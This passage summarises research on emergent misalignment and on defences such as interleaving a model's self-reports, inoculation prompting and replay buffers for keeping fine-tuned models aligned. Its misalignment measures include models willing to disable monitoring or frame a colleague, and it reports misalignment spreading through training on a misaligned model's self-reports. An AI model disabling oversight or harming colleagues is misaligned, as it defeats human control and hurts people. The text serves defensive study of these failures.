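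### Replaying a model's statements about itself

In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a less obvious kind of material. They suspected that emergent misalignment disrupts a model's stable character as an assistant. When they asked misaligned models "Who are you?" 100 times, most gave many different answers and often failed to name their developer correctly.

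The mixing experiment fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers expressing unpopular aesthetic preferences, which can cause emergent misalignment. This data was interleaved with self-reports, which are the model's answers to questions from a dataset about AI consciousness. Comparison runs either interleaved ordinary benign instructions instead or used inoculation prompting. The added data made up 1% to 33% of the mixture.

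The misalignment score, from 0 to 1, was the average of four measures: errors on TruthfulQA, bad answers to the eight standard open-ended questions, willingness to disable monitoring, and willingness to frame a colleague. The original model scored 0.03, and the model scored 0.49 after the harmful training. Self-reports reduced the score more than benign instructions or inoculation prompting did. Combining self-reports with inoculation prompting worked better than either alone, and also reduced the misbehaviour that prompts similar to the inoculation prompt could trigger.

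At a share of 33%, interleaving adds 50% more training examples, while inoculation prompting adds none. Comparing interleaved self-reports with interleaved benign instructions is fairer, because both were used at the same shares. With the combined defence, the model learned fewer of the intended unpopular tastes as the share of self-reports rose, though it still learned some at 33%.

The result is narrow because the main comparison used only one model and one harmful dataset. Self-reports worked less well when GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code. Tagade and colleagues link this to the model's answers about its identity, which insecure code left largely unchanged. Another possible explanation for the main result is that self-reports resemble some of the test questions, such as what the model would wish for, more closely than ordinary instructions do. Adding the original model's answers to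 questions on other subjects would help distinguish between the two explanations.

In a related experiment by Tagade and colleagues, good examples repaired a model after harmful training more reliably than they protected it beforehand. After the harmful training, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 2,000 examples of correct medical advice, correct financial advice, general knowledge or recognising its own summaries. Each kind lowered average misalignment to between 0.05 and 0.08. When the examples came before the harmful training, only the self-recognition task improved all four measures. Qwen2.5-32B became more misaligned from training on risky financial advice if it had first been trained on correct medical or financial advice.

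Training on self-reports can also do harm. When the researchers trained the original GPT-4.1 on self-reports from its misaligned version, it became at least as misaligned overall as that version. Replayed statements should therefore come from the original model, as the safety answers in self-training do.

### Building and testing a wider buffer

Before the update, a developer who is satisfied with a model's conduct could collect its advice on a range of dilemmas and its answers to ordinary questions about privacy, fairness and honesty. The developer could then use logit distillation on these answers, since that method best preserved existing refusals. The developer would need to correct any poor answers and use supervised replay for those instead. These suggestions assume that findings about refusals apply to other behaviour, so the developer needs to check them.

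A useful comparison would run the same update with several buffers, each containing the same number of trained tokens. One would contain only refusals, another would combine refusals with helpful answers, and others would replace part of that data with dilemmas, documents or self-reports.

Tests already exist for some of the missing behaviour. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes public benchmarks for ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and violations of privacy. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) places the values Claude expresses in real conversations on four scales, including one from emotional warmth to rigour. The second method can reveal a change that nobody thought to test for, but the developer still has to decide whether it is a fault.
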